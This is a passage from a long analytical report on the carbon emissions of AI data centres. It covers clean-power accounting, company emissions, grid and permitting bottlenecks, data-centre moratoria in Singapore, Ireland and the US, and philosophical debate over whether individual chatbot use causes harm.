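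| Someone would have built the farm anyway | 0 t | 622 t | +934 t |

Neither method measures the actual change. Annual matching is accurate only in the first row, a case that becomes less realistic as a region adds solar farms that all produce at noon. Hourly matching is stricter and gives the owner a reason to pay for batteries, wind, geothermal or nuclear power to cover the night. But it doesn't test for additionality either, so a company could score 100% by buying every hour's supply from an old nuclear plant, without adding any clean power.

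In 2025, Google began using certificates that record the hour when clean power was generated. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* says they are meant to encourage storage and power sources that run on demand. The GHG Protocol, whose rules most large companies use to count their emissions, has proposed making hourly matching standard. Its *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* also proposes that the clean power must come from a region that can physically supply the user. Under the present rules, a company can count solar power generated in Texas towards the electricity used by a data centre in Virginia.

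Companies that responded to the proposal worried about the cost of handling and auditing so much data, and some wanted hourly matching to be optional, according to Trellis. The GHG Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, said more respondents favoured a stricter standard than any other option, though they disagreed about the details. A working group is now looking for a compromise. The first draft of a combined standard isn't due until the second quarter of 2027, according to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*, so annual matching will remain the norm through years of rapid construction.

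### What the companies have contracted and emitted

The emissions figures in the middle columns below are for purchased electricity. The last column covers all the emissions the company reports, including those from its suppliers, after subtracting the effect of contracts.

| Company | Clean power contracted (GW) | Electricity emissions by location (million tonnes) | Electricity emissions by contract (million tonnes) | Latest annual change in total emissions |
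|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | nearly 35 | 15.15 | 2.82 | +18% |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 40 | 12.03 | 2.71 | +25% |
| Amazon, 2025 | 42 | 21.82 | 3.74 | +16% |
| Meta, 2024 | almost 29 | 5.97 | 0.001 | +45% (2025) |

The capacity figures come from ESG Post's *Google cuts operational emissions amid AI energy surge*, Quartz (2026), Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* and Meta's *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025). Amazon's emissions figures come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on the company and cover warehouses and shops as well as data centres. Meta's emissions figures come from its *Independent Accountants' Review Report* (2025).

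*Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta's total emissions for 2025, including suppliers, were 21.7 million tonnes by location and 11.9 million by contract. Emissions from its electricity use grew by almost 38%, which would put them at about 8.2 million tonnes by location. Meta is now reconsidering its goal of net-zero emissions in 2030 and is the first of the four companies to say so publicly.

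Contracts therefore remove more than four-fifths of the electricity emissions these companies report. Google publishes both numbers, and some of its contracts have certainly led to new plants, so Ressel, of the campaign group Kairos Fellowship, went too far in telling Computer Weekly that it uses contracts for power bought elsewhere "to obscure real emissions". But location-based figures are a better guide to whether the grids that supply the data centres are getting cleaner, and Google's are discouraging. Its location-based emissions were 15.15 million tonnes for 44 TWh of energy, or 344 grams per kWh, almost unchanged from 345 grams the year before. Its electricity use grew by 37% in 2025.

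Microsoft has 19 of its 40 contracted gigawatts running, and is the only one of the four to give a clear figure. Google signed for more than 12 gigawatts in 2025, which could power a country the size of Greece "once operational", according to Brandt in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. Despite that record year, the share of Google's electricity that was carbon-free hour by hour stayed roughly flat, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). New data centres are starting up before the clean plants signed for in the same year.

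The averages also combine very different regions. Contracts cut Google's reported electricity emissions by 93% in North America but only 16% in Asia and the Pacific, where 13% of its electricity is carbon-free, according to S&P Global (2026). Singapore, Taiwan and Japan have little spare land for solar and wind farms. Eco-Business' *Chinese and US tech firms drive bulk of digital power use* reports that digital companies in North America get 68% of their electricity from renewables, compared with 18.5% for those in East Asia and the Pacific.

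Microsoft's accounts suggest that some of its clean power is generated far from its data centres. The company reports 2.71 million tonnes of emissions from electricity. If its contracts left only 2.5 TWh uncovered, that electricity would have to emit about 1,090 grams per kWh to account for the total, more than a typical coal plant. More likely, some of the contracts count towards the company's global clean power percentage but can't offset emissions in Asia, where it reports most of the tonnes.

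These emissions will probably keep growing. *Hyperscaler emissions expected to jump 60 percent in 2026* (Giles, 2026) describes a forecast that an economist derived from the largest cloud companies' financial data. Spending is a crude proxy for emissions, but it includes suppliers as well as electricity. That matters because Google attributes 15.9 million tonnes of emissions to suppliers and other indirect sources, more than five times its contract-based figure for electricity.

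Amazon has a new target to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. If its electricity use triples over that period, it can meet the target while emitting 5% more from electricity than it did in 2019.

### Why clean supply is slow to arrive

Meta's executives blame the slowdown in clean energy on waits for grid connections and permits. Power plants queue for connections, as data centres do. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) counted about 2,300 gigawatts of proposed US generation and storage in the queue at the end of 2024, most of it solar, batteries and wind. A typical project that opened in 2023 had requested its connection nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for one that opened in 2008. By the end of 2024, developers had built only 13% of the capacity for which they had requested connections between 2000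 and 2019.

Developers file some speculative requests to connect plants to the grid, and each one lengthens the wait for the others because the grid operator has to study how every new plant would affect its lines. If the operator finds that a line is too weak, the developer has to pay for a stronger one or withdraw, and a withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of other projects.

Long-distance lines take even longer. Developers proposed the SunZia line in 2006 and started building it in 2023. It carries wind power from New Mexico towards Arizona and California. A line like that needs approval from several governments and consent from many landowners, any of whom can delay it. A data centre takes a couple of years to build, so its owner can't wait for a new line.

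Federal policy has also turned against wind and solar. The tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025 ends their main tax credits early. A project that hadn't started construction by 4 July 2026 has to be running by the end of 2027 to qualify. The credit covers about 30% of a solar farm's cost, so an owner who loses it pays the full cost instead of 70%, an increase of about 43%. Projects that started in time generally have four years to finish, so the full effect on construction won't appear until near the end of the decade. Batteries, geothermal and nuclear plants keep their credits into the 2030s.

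Technology companies can absorb the extra cost better than most buyers because electricity is a small part of what they spend on AI, but money doesn't help with permits. In August 2025 the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. A court let work resume a month later, but lenders have to consider the risk of another such order.

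The shortage of gas turbines described earlier slows fossil supply too. That gives solar farms with batteries an advantage where they can get land and a grid connection, since their parts arrive much sooner. The companies seem to recognize this advantage, judging by their record contracts, but their gas projects suggest that they don't want to depend on it.

### Reforming grid connections

Governments can speed up grid connections without building anything by removing weak applications and approving strong ones faster. BloombergNEF reviewed such policies in 17 markets in November 2026 and found that most were too new to judge how much time they save or how they affect emissions.

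The best evidence supports making applicants risk money. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for the utility Ohio Power that requires new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A company that requests 500 megawatts and uses 100 would pay for 425. This tariff caused the drop in requests mentioned earlier, from more than 30 gigawatts to 13.

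The drop helps the climate if the utility then orders fewer gas plants, but it is unclear from the count what happened to the other 17 gigawatts. Many requests were probably speculative or filed with several utilities at once, but a developer who dislikes the tariff can also take the project to another state or burn gas on site for power.

Simple maturity tests, such as proof that the developer controls the land, are now common. BloombergNEF found little evidence that strict tests speed anything up. Spain goes further and ranks applications by sustainability, while Germany gives more weight to whether a project is technically ready. Neither considers price, though the French utility EDF does when it invites bids for its sites.

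Other rules let a data centre connect sooner if its owner brings new generation to the grid. These rules come close to making additionality a legal requirement, but whether the new power is clean depends on what counts as generation. In many parts of the United States, a gas plant qualifies. Ireland adds a requirement for new renewable power equal to 80% of the data centre's annual demand.

BloombergNEF recommends connecting data centres to the grid faster in rich countries, mainly because the grid there is cleaner than on-site gas. But it warns that in countries with quick connections and coal-heavy grids, faster connections can mean burning more coal unless clean capacity also grows.

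Electricity prices are the main reason voters care about these rules, and the evidence on whether new demand raises them is mixed. The IEA finds that new demand can raise prices where supply is tight, but can lower them elsewhere by spreading the grid's fixed costs across more customers. Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that US states with faster-growing demand tended to have smaller price rises over the previous five years. But in the mid-Atlantic region, which includes Virginia and Ohio, the grid's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of securing power plants for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. These findings differ mostly because many states had plenty of spare capacity for years, and it is now running out where data centres cluster.

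### Flexible demand

A grid has to meet its highest demand, which may last only a few dozen hours a year, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that uses less power during those peak hours can connect without new power plants. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much new demand grids could serve this way.

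"Rethinking Load Growth" used hourly demand data from 22 US grids that together cover 95% of the country's peak demand. For each grid, it added a constant new load and calculated how often the total would exceed the highest demand the grid had already planned for. The new customers would have to cut back during those hours. If they gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, the grids could take 76 gigawatts of new load, about a tenth of national peak demand. At 1%, the grids could take 126 gigawatts.

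Cutting data centres' electricity use by 0.25% over a year is equivalent to shutting them down completely for 22 hours. The cuts would instead be partial and spread over about 85 hours a year, in episodes of around two hours, and the data centres would keep at least half their load for most of that time. The estimate ignores bottlenecks on individual power lines, so the grid has less room for new demand than it suggests, and much less in congested areas like northern Virginia.

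In May 2025 the start-up Emerald AI tested software that slows or pauses jobs that can wait, using 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix. The software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours during peak demand, while the other jobs kept to their agreed speeds. The trial was small, at about a thousandth of the size of a large AI cluster. A few months later Google signed commercial agreements with two US utilities to reduce its AI work when the grid is strained. The IEA wants grid operators to offer faster connections to data centres that can be flexible in this way. It also expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, which could help too.

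Operators are reluctant to leave expensive chips idle, but giving up a few dozen hours a year makes sense for almost any developer waiting in a queue. A developer who avoids a three-year wait this way gains about 26,000 hours of use.

Flexibility reduces the need for new gas plants, and so the risk of lock-in, but it doesn't make the electricity clean. Seventy-six gigawatts running almost all year would use about 660 TWh, more than three times what US data centres used in 2024. If existing gas plants supplied all of it, they would emit around 260 million tonnes of CO2. The plan is good for the climate only if clean plants are built afterwards, and there is less pressure to build them once the grid can already serve its new customers.

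### Emissions caps

Added demand has a quite different effect where the law limits total emissions. In the European Union, power plants and heavy industry must hand in an allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and governments issue a fixed number each year. Under the 2023 revision of the law, that number falls by 4.3% a year until 2027 and by 4.4% a year after that.

Suppose the cap is 1,000 tonnes, and a new data centre makes a gas plant emit 5 tonnes more. The plant's owner has to buy 5 more allowances. The price rises until another company, such as a cement works or a coal plant, finds it cheaper to cut 5 tonnes than to keep its allowances. Total emissions stay at 1,000 tonnes, but the carbon price is higher.

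Europe's emissions cap undercuts the climate case for restricting data centres there, and undercuts the case for voluntary clean-power purchases just as much, because a solar farm that displaces gas frees allowances for someone else to use. A company that wants to lower emissions under a cap has to buy allowances and cancel them, or persuade politicians to issue fewer.

Extra demand can raise total emissions somewhat even under a cap. The EU moves surplus allowances into a reserve and has cancelled some of them. Extra demand shrinks the surplus, so fewer allowances are cancelled. High prices also put pressure on governments to loosen the cap, and the cap doesn't cover emissions from making chips in Taiwan. Still, emissions from a gas plant in Frankfurt have to fit within a shrinking total, while those from a plant in Texas add to emissions without any such limit. The United States has no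 national cap, though some north-eastern and west-coast states have their own.

### The Antalya pledge

Governments discussed clean power for AI at COP31, the UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The hosts launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* on 16 November. Its signatories agree to act on clean and efficient infrastructure, responsible design and purchasing, reporting of environmental impacts, and support for using AI against climate change, particularly in poorer countries.

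The signatories promise steps such as "increasing the share" of data centres that run on zero- and low-emission energy, without a target or a date. The pledge doesn't require additionality or hourly matching, so a company could comply by buying certificates from old dams. Governments can also choose optional commitments in an annex. The strongest energy commitment is to "progressively require" AI infrastructure to use zero- and low-emission power, which would matter if a large country put it into law. The pledge is voluntary and, by its own terms, creates no new obligations.

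The COP31 AI pledge attracted 90 endorsements at its launch, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). (The UN's news service, republished by allAfrica (2026), counted 80, along with 271 individual commitments.) Only nine of the signatories were countries, and of those only South Korea had a sizeable AI industry. Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign. The United States did not attend the talks. Google, Microsoft and Meta didn't respond to questions about the pledge, and Amazon declined to comment. Signatories are to review their progress at each year's climate talks until 2030, and new ones can join until the end of the 2027 meeting.

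## What restrictions on data centres have achieved

There is little evidence so far that restrictions on data centres have lowered emissions, which the case for opposing AI depends on. Singapore and Dublin restricted new data centres for years. Much of Singapore's demand moved to Malaysia, and data centres in Ireland nearly doubled their electricity use after the limits began. American moratoria are newer, and most have delayed very little, though a freeze on permits in Texas could be the first to slow construction nationally.

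### Singapore's pause

In 2019 Singapore's government told data-centre companies that it was pausing the industry's growth. The country's Economic Development Board later explained that data centres use a lot of land, water and energy, and that their growth had to fit Singapore's climate commitments. The pause stopped new approvals until January 2022. Companies could still build sites already authorised, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*.

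Since then, companies have had to compete for new capacity. In the first round, four winners shared about 80 megawatts, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023). In August 2026, four winners shared another 200 megawatts, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2026). Each round drew more than 20 proposals. These additions are modest compared with the roughly 1,400 megawatts Singapore already had, and they take years to build. DayOne, which is using capacity from the first round, planned to open the first phase of its 20-megawatt site in 2026, seven years after the pause began.

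Meanwhile, data centres spread in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor had 10 megawatts of capacity running in 2021 and over 900 at the end of 2025, according to Kontinentalist's *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*. By mid-2026 it had 1,110 megawatts, with another 602 under construction, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). One DayOne campus there has 473 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. That is nearly six times what Singapore awarded to all four winners in 2023. Workers began clearing land for the campus a month before that award.

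The pause explains only part of this growth, because Johor also offered low costs, generous tax exemptions and quick grid connections. More than half of Johor's data centres are larger than 100 megawatts, according to AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), and Singapore might not have had room for many of those even without the pause. But some projects did move. Kontinentalist describes an operator that bought land in both Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam during the pause, then built in Johor first because approvals came faster.

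The move from Singapore to Johor probably raised emissions, because Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from gas, while Johor's power plants burn mainly gas and coal, according to a Wood Mackenzie analysis quoted by EdgeProp.

### Dublin's grid limits and Ireland's renewable power rule

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told the grid companies to consider whether each proposed data centre was in an area with spare grid capacity, and whether it could generate its own electricity or cut its use when supplies were tight. Dublin never had a formal ban, but the area had no spare capacity, and the national grid operator, EirGrid, indicated that it was unlikely to offer new connections there before 2028.

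Data centres that already had contracts kept opening and filling up with servers. Electricity use by data centres in Ireland rose from about 4 TWh in 2021 to 7.66 TWh in 2025. But annual growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2024 and 2025, which is what one would expect if the limits took effect gradually as older contracts ran out.

Some developers in Ireland without a grid connection arranged to generate their own power using gas from the gas network. The Irish grid gets about a third of its electricity from wind, so on-site gas may well have been dirtier than grid power. Other projects presumably went abroad, but they are hard to trace because Dublin has no obvious nearby destination for them, as Singapore has in Johor.

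In December 2025 Ireland's regulator adopted conditions for new data centres. Each must provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its demand. It must also meet 80% of its annual electricity use with additional renewable power generated in the country, and has up to six years to do so. A 100-megawatt data centre at full load uses 876 GWh a year, so its owner would need 701 GWh of new renewable power. That would take about 270 megawatts of wind turbines averaging 30% of full output.

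This rule is close to what people who want to fix the grid ask for. But the generators can burn gas, and the 80% requirement applies to the whole year, so a data centre can still depend on gas when there is no wind. The rule is also too new to judge by its results. Under the EU's emissions cap, any of these measures will change Ireland's emissions more than Europe's.

### American moratoria in late 2026

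Nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban by 7 October 2026, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Other counts differ because they use different definitions. In August, Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited more than 530 local laws, including some that restrict data centres without banning them. That month, Korolov's *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (2026) cited a tracker that listed only 127 jurisdictions besides New York State.

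Voters mostly support these limits. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 local ballot results went against data-centre development. State politicians have been more cautious. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), but later signed a law that excludes data centres from some tax incentives.

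The restrictions vary a great deal in what they stop and for how long:

| Place | What it stops | Until |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | New very large data centres | Mid-2027 |
| Texas | New grid approvals and state environmental permits | No fixed date |
| Oregon | Use of state land, and air and water-discharge permits | 1 July 2027 |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Rezoning and building-permit applications | 30 June 2027 |
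| Monterey Park, California | All new data centres | Permanent |

The main sources are *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) for Texas and Oregon, and *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) for Edmond. In Monterey Park, 88% of voters approved the ban. None of these measures closes a data centre that is already running.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, checked individual projects to see what local moratoria had delayed. In October it found that about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity was in areas with a moratorium, but only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, was likely to be late. Most of the other projects had legal protection or wouldn't need the paused approval until after the pause ended. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports these figures, which leave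 out the Texas permit freeze.

Some moratoria have no project to delay. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that governments increasingly act before anyone has proposed a data centre. Tilton's *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (2026) reports that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while developers are heading for rural ones.

Local opposition has had more effect than the moratoria alone. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by Korolov. Opponents can persuade a council to refuse a single project even where there is no general ban.

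### How much the November elections could change

State governments can stop much more than towns can, because they issue permits that nearly every large project needs. After the midterm elections on 3 November, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is more than the 114 gigawatts of data-centre capacity installed worldwide.

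The 191 gigawatts is an estimate of how much capacity is exposed, not how much will be cancelled. Developers would never have built much of it anyway. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that James Burke, who runs the power company Vistra, blames speculation by developers for overstated connection queues, especially in Texas.

*Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) uses a different project list. It counts 158.6 gigawatts in nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised a pause or already imposed one. Thomas considers the 56.7 gigawatts under construction nationwide less exposed, because the pledges target new construction.

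These restrictions will have little effect on the data centres due in 2027. Barkin and colleagues find that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the 20 leading states, or roughly 25 gigawatts, is already under construction. They expect the country to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, most of which developers haven't started building.

Texas accounts for almost 30% of those 2028 additions. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium until the state passes new laws, though Republicans still control the state senate. The permit freeze will have lasted about eight months if it continues until the legislative session ends on 31 May, or almost a year if it continues until new laws take effect in late summer.

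### When a local ban raises emissions

A project blocked in one place may be cancelled, wait for the ban to end, move to another grid or switch to on-site gas. Suppose a region bans ten data centres, each of which would draw 100 megawatts all year. The region's grid runs on gas, with an assumed carbon intensity of 400 grams per kWh, so the ban prevents 3.5 million tonnes of emissions a year there. The only other place to build has a grid that burns a lot of coal, with an assumed intensity of 700 grams per kWh.

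| Projects that move | Emissions prevented (million tonnes a year) | Emissions added elsewhere (million tonnes a year) | Net change (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3.7 | +0.2 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 6.1 | +2.6 |

The ban raises total emissions if more than 400 ÷ 700, or 57%, of the projects move. In general, it backfires when:

**share of projects that move > carbon intensity at home ÷ carbon intensity at the destination**

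A ban in the coal-heavy region can't backfire in this way, because even if all ten projects moved to the cleaner grid, emissions would fall by 2.6 million tonnes a year. The formula should use marginal emissions intensities, which are hard to know. The result also changes if either region has an emissions cap or if the projects add new clean power plants.

The formula also works for on-site gas. Simple-cycle turbines emit about 600 grams per kWh, so if a region whose grid emits 400 grams per kWh refuses only grid connections, emissions will rise if more than two-thirds of the refused projects build such turbines instead. In August, Texas began auditing requests to join its grid, but developers could still avoid the delay by generating power from gas on site. The state's September freeze on environmental permits blocked that option too, because a gas plant needs an air permit.

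If a ban only delays a project, it postpones the project's emissions. Delaying one of the 100-megawatt data centres by a year avoids about 350,000 tonnes of emissions in that year, but the data centre may then close a year later. The delay still reduces total emissions if the grid is cleaner by the time the project opens.

Displacement does happen in the United States. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after opposition in Memphis. But one case doesn't show how often projects move, and the American counts above measure laws, gigawatts and dollars, not tonnes of CO2. To estimate the effect on emissions, researchers would have to find out what happened to each blocked project, which power plants supplied it, and who used the grid capacity it would have taken. The use of that capacity matters because connecting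 an electric bus depot sooner would count in the ban's favour, while connecting another data centre would cancel out the benefit.

### Slower construction and better terms

The AI Now Institute uses the Memphis case to argue for a federal moratorium, because scattered bans leave developers plenty of other places to build. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* objects that slower construction won't stop the demand for computing. That is true, but companies can't meet that demand without data centres.

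Whether widespread bans reduce total computing depends on whether chips or sites with power are scarcer. If chips are scarcer, a company that can't install them in one state will install them in another, and total electricity use will hardly change. If sites are scarcer, each site lost means less computing until someone builds a replacement. Chips are scarce now, which helps explain why local bans have made so little difference. But a long freeze in Texas could make sites scarcer than chips, because few other places could take on nearly a third of the country's new capacity at short notice. So far, the only evidence for a national slowdown is forecasts. Analysts at BNP Paribas, quoted by S&P Global, said in August that the Texas audit and a new permitting order in Pennsylvania could delay grid connections by several months.

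There is better evidence that restrictions win concessions. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that many communities have used their pauses to negotiate benefits. Barkin and colleagues report that developers now offer credits towards household electricity bills, and that Amazon and Google have started to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept their projects secret. Pennsylvania's new standards include public meetings, local jobs and cleaner backup generators, according to Capstone's *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*.

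Few of these terms do much to reduce carbon emissions. Cleaner backup generators mainly reduce local air pollution, and bill credits don't change how a power plant runs. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants data centres to bring their own energy, which could mean burning gas on site.

Singapore has used its limits on new data centres to get companies to commit to cleaner power. Its 2026 round drew more than 20 proposals for 200 megawatts, so the government could choose companies that offered it. The winners committed to run more than half of their capacity on green energy, such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or ammonia, and solar panels on buildings. The announcement of the 2023 winners emphasised efficient equipment and included no such commitment. The 2026 winners still have to find enough of these fuels, which are expensive and in short supply.

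## Whether the emissions make building or using AI wrong

Asking a chatbot a question does so little climate damage that almost any benefit outweighs it. Building a data centre is harder to judge. That one decision can add millions of tonnes of CO2 a year, and whether it is justified can depend on what the builder or the government does later.

### Masley's case for using chatbots freely

In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Andy Masley argues that giving up chatbots is a pointless way to help the climate. He estimates that a prompt causes 0.28 grams of CO2, counting training, hardware and idle chips. An average American emits about 150,000 times that in a day. In a July interview, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he said it would take 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise a person's footprint by 1%. He thinks people who spend the day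 sending prompts and reading the answers probably emit less than usual, because they aren't driving or shopping.

Masley also thinks that worrying about chatbots' emissions wastes the climate movement's attention. In *For the climate, little things don't add up*, he imagines three people. Kate joins a committee of 500 that works for a year to keep a nuclear plant open for another decade. Bob goes vegan for a year, and Freddy gives up a habit of 2,000 prompts a day. Masley credits Kate with preventing 70,000 tonnes of emissions, Bob with 0.4 and Freddy with 0.2. Kate's figure assumes that the committee succeeds and that the plant would otherwise have closed. But even if the committee had only a 1% chance of making the difference, her expected share would be 700 tonnes, or 3,500 times Freddy's. That is a good reason to put political work first, though Freddy could do both. Masley also cites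 polls in which most Americans say they rarely discuss climate change, but the polls don't show that worrying about chatbots makes people do less about anything else.

The usual reply is that small amounts add up when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Masley answers that they add up to the same small share. If an activity makes up 1/10,000 of each person's emissions, it makes up about 1/10,000 of the world's. He estimates that all AI emitted about 30 million tonnes in 2024, or 0.07% of the global total. (He also writes that 100 prompts a day would add 0.007% to a person's emissions, but his own figures give 0.07% for an American.)

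Shares are useful for setting priorities, but they don't show whether a particular use is worth its emissions. Good Thoughts' *How to Think about Collective Impact* describes the opposite mistakes of treating a small contribution as zero and treating it as the whole problem. Avoiding both means comparing each use's harm with its benefit. A pointless habit that adds 0.07% to someone's emissions is worth dropping, while a useful one that adds 2% may be worth keeping.

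Agents weaken Masley's argument more than the reply that small emissions add up. Hausfather reports in The Climate Brink that he typed only about 20 prompts a day, but at that rate his coding agent would emit 370 kg a year, nearly twice as much as Freddy's 2,000 daily chats. A return flight between San Francisco and New York emits about twice that 370 kg. Agents can also run while their user does something else, so they don't necessarily replace a more polluting activity. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) agrees with Masley about ordinary chat but calls himself an "extreme power user" because he often runs two or three agents at once. He compares his use to keeping an extra refrigerator, and says such things "would make me think twice", in a passage quoted on the blog Ftrain.

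Masley limits his claim to chatbots and image generators. In 2025, after reading that a five-second AI video could take 944 Wh, he advised people to avoid generating video unless they expected something valuable from it (*Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*). Hausfather doesn't recommend that people feel guilty about using AI or give it up, even for agents. He sends simple jobs to smaller models, which he estimates use one-fifth to one-seventh as much energy per token, and says that running the same work on largely clean power would cut his footprint by about 90%.

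In *Oh I’m using more energy. I should really try to reduce it*, Belshaw objects that Masley compares a single prompt with things people do much less often, and that companies push AI into products whether or not users want it. The first objection is fair, but the total for a year of ordinary chat is still small. The second is a better reason to regulate companies than to blame users, and Belshaw himself wants regulation.

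Using AI also gives companies a reason to build more data centres. Hannah Ritchie, a data researcher quoted by Willison, accepts that AI's total demand is a problem but says that chatbot queries are a small part of it. A subscription could lead to more emissions than the queries themselves. Eight short questions a day use about 1 kWh a year. If a company spent all of a $20 monthly subscription on data centres, the money would pay for 200 to 240 kWh of computing a year, based on the IEA's cost figures. At 400 grams per kWh, that would emit 80 to 100 kg, about 200 times as much as the questions but still less than 1% of an average American's emissions. Cancelling the subscription might save less than this, because while chips are scarce the company can sell the same capacity to someone else.

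### Whether one person's emissions do any harm

Philosophers had this argument about cars long before chatbots. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling SUV for fun. He thought it might be better not to, but that nobody is morally obliged to stay at home. He argued that climate change will happen whether or not he takes the drive, and that one drive could never cause it.

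Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that an act can sometimes do harm even when it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the result. Suppose five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger inside, and three would be enough. *It's Not My Fault* argues that a sixth person who joins in shares the blame because they intend harm and are doing something unusual. It compares the Sunday driver instead to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already flooding. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that pressing governments to act matters more than avoiding emissions of one's own.

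The explanation has problems. Someone who helped push the car for exercise, knowing about the passenger, would share the blame without intending harm. Whether an act is unusual also seems irrelevant. Using a chatbot was unusual in 2022 and is ordinary now, but that change didn't make its emissions less harmful. The same reasoning may also imply that nobody has to write letters or vote, because one letter or vote rarely changes a climate law.

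John Nolt and John Broome take the opposite view, that each person's emissions do harm in expectation. If one tonne in every million tips a river over a levee and causes $100 million of damage, the expected damage from each tonne is $100. This holds even though any particular tonne will probably do nothing and nobody can trace a flood to one driver.

Nolt estimated in 2011 that the average American is responsible for the suffering or death of one person. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, explains that Nolt assumed two billion people might suffer or die because of climate change over the next thousand years, then multiplied that number by the average American's share of emissions, roughly one two-billionth. The result is an average and depends heavily on the guess of two billion victims.

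In his 2012 book *Climate Matters*, Broome argued that harming others for one's own benefit is unjust, and that people should cancel their emissions by buying offsets. *How much harm does each of us do?* (Broome, 2021) estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. If lifetime emissions of about 1,270 tonnes have those effects, an agent task that emits 60 grams shortens other people's lives by a total of one to ten seconds. A short chat answer shortens them by at most a fiftieth of a second, and a year of Hausfather's agent use shortens them by between one and 17 hours.

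Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What’s Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, considered the argument from expected harm and still defended the Sunday drive. Other philosophers doubt the calculation of expected harm itself. According to *Re-defining Sustainability*, Bernward Gesang argues that one person's emissions may be unable to make any morally significant difference, and Julia Nefsky argues that the approach fails where there is no precise fact about whether an outcome is harmful. Howard Nye defends the approach against both objections. Budolfson criticises both Broome and Sinnott-Armstrong, and argues that nobody has to make a sacrifice they know is large and futile.

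Expected harm seems the better guide, because nobody knows which emissions will make the difference, and a large total harm has to come from individual emissions. But if giving up a chatbot only frees a chip for another customer, doing so may achieve almost nothing, even though the emissions are harmful. In any case, most uses of AI need very little benefit to outweigh a few seconds of expected harm. The uses that fail this test are those with no real benefit to anyone, such as Hausfather's example of using five agents to settle a bar bet.

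### The cost-benefit test for building

A company planning a one-gigawatt data centre can't use Sinnott-Armstrong's defence. Running at full power on a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, the site would cause 3.5 million tonnes of emissions a year. Economists weigh such harm against benefits using the social cost of carbon, the value in today's money of all the damage one more tonne of CO2 will do.

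Economists estimate the social cost of carbon by running a model of the climate and economy twice, once with an extra tonne of emissions. The difference gives the added damage in each future year, from causes such as heat deaths, lost crops and rising seas. They then give later damage less weight, which is called discounting. At a discount rate of 2% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a central estimate of $190 a tonne in 2023, using a 2% rate. Its estimate was $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%.

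The table applies the $190 figure to examples from earlier sections. The first two rows and the data centre assume 400 grams per kWh.

| Activity | Emissions | Climate damage |
|---|---|---|
| One short chat answer | 0.14 g | $0.00003 |
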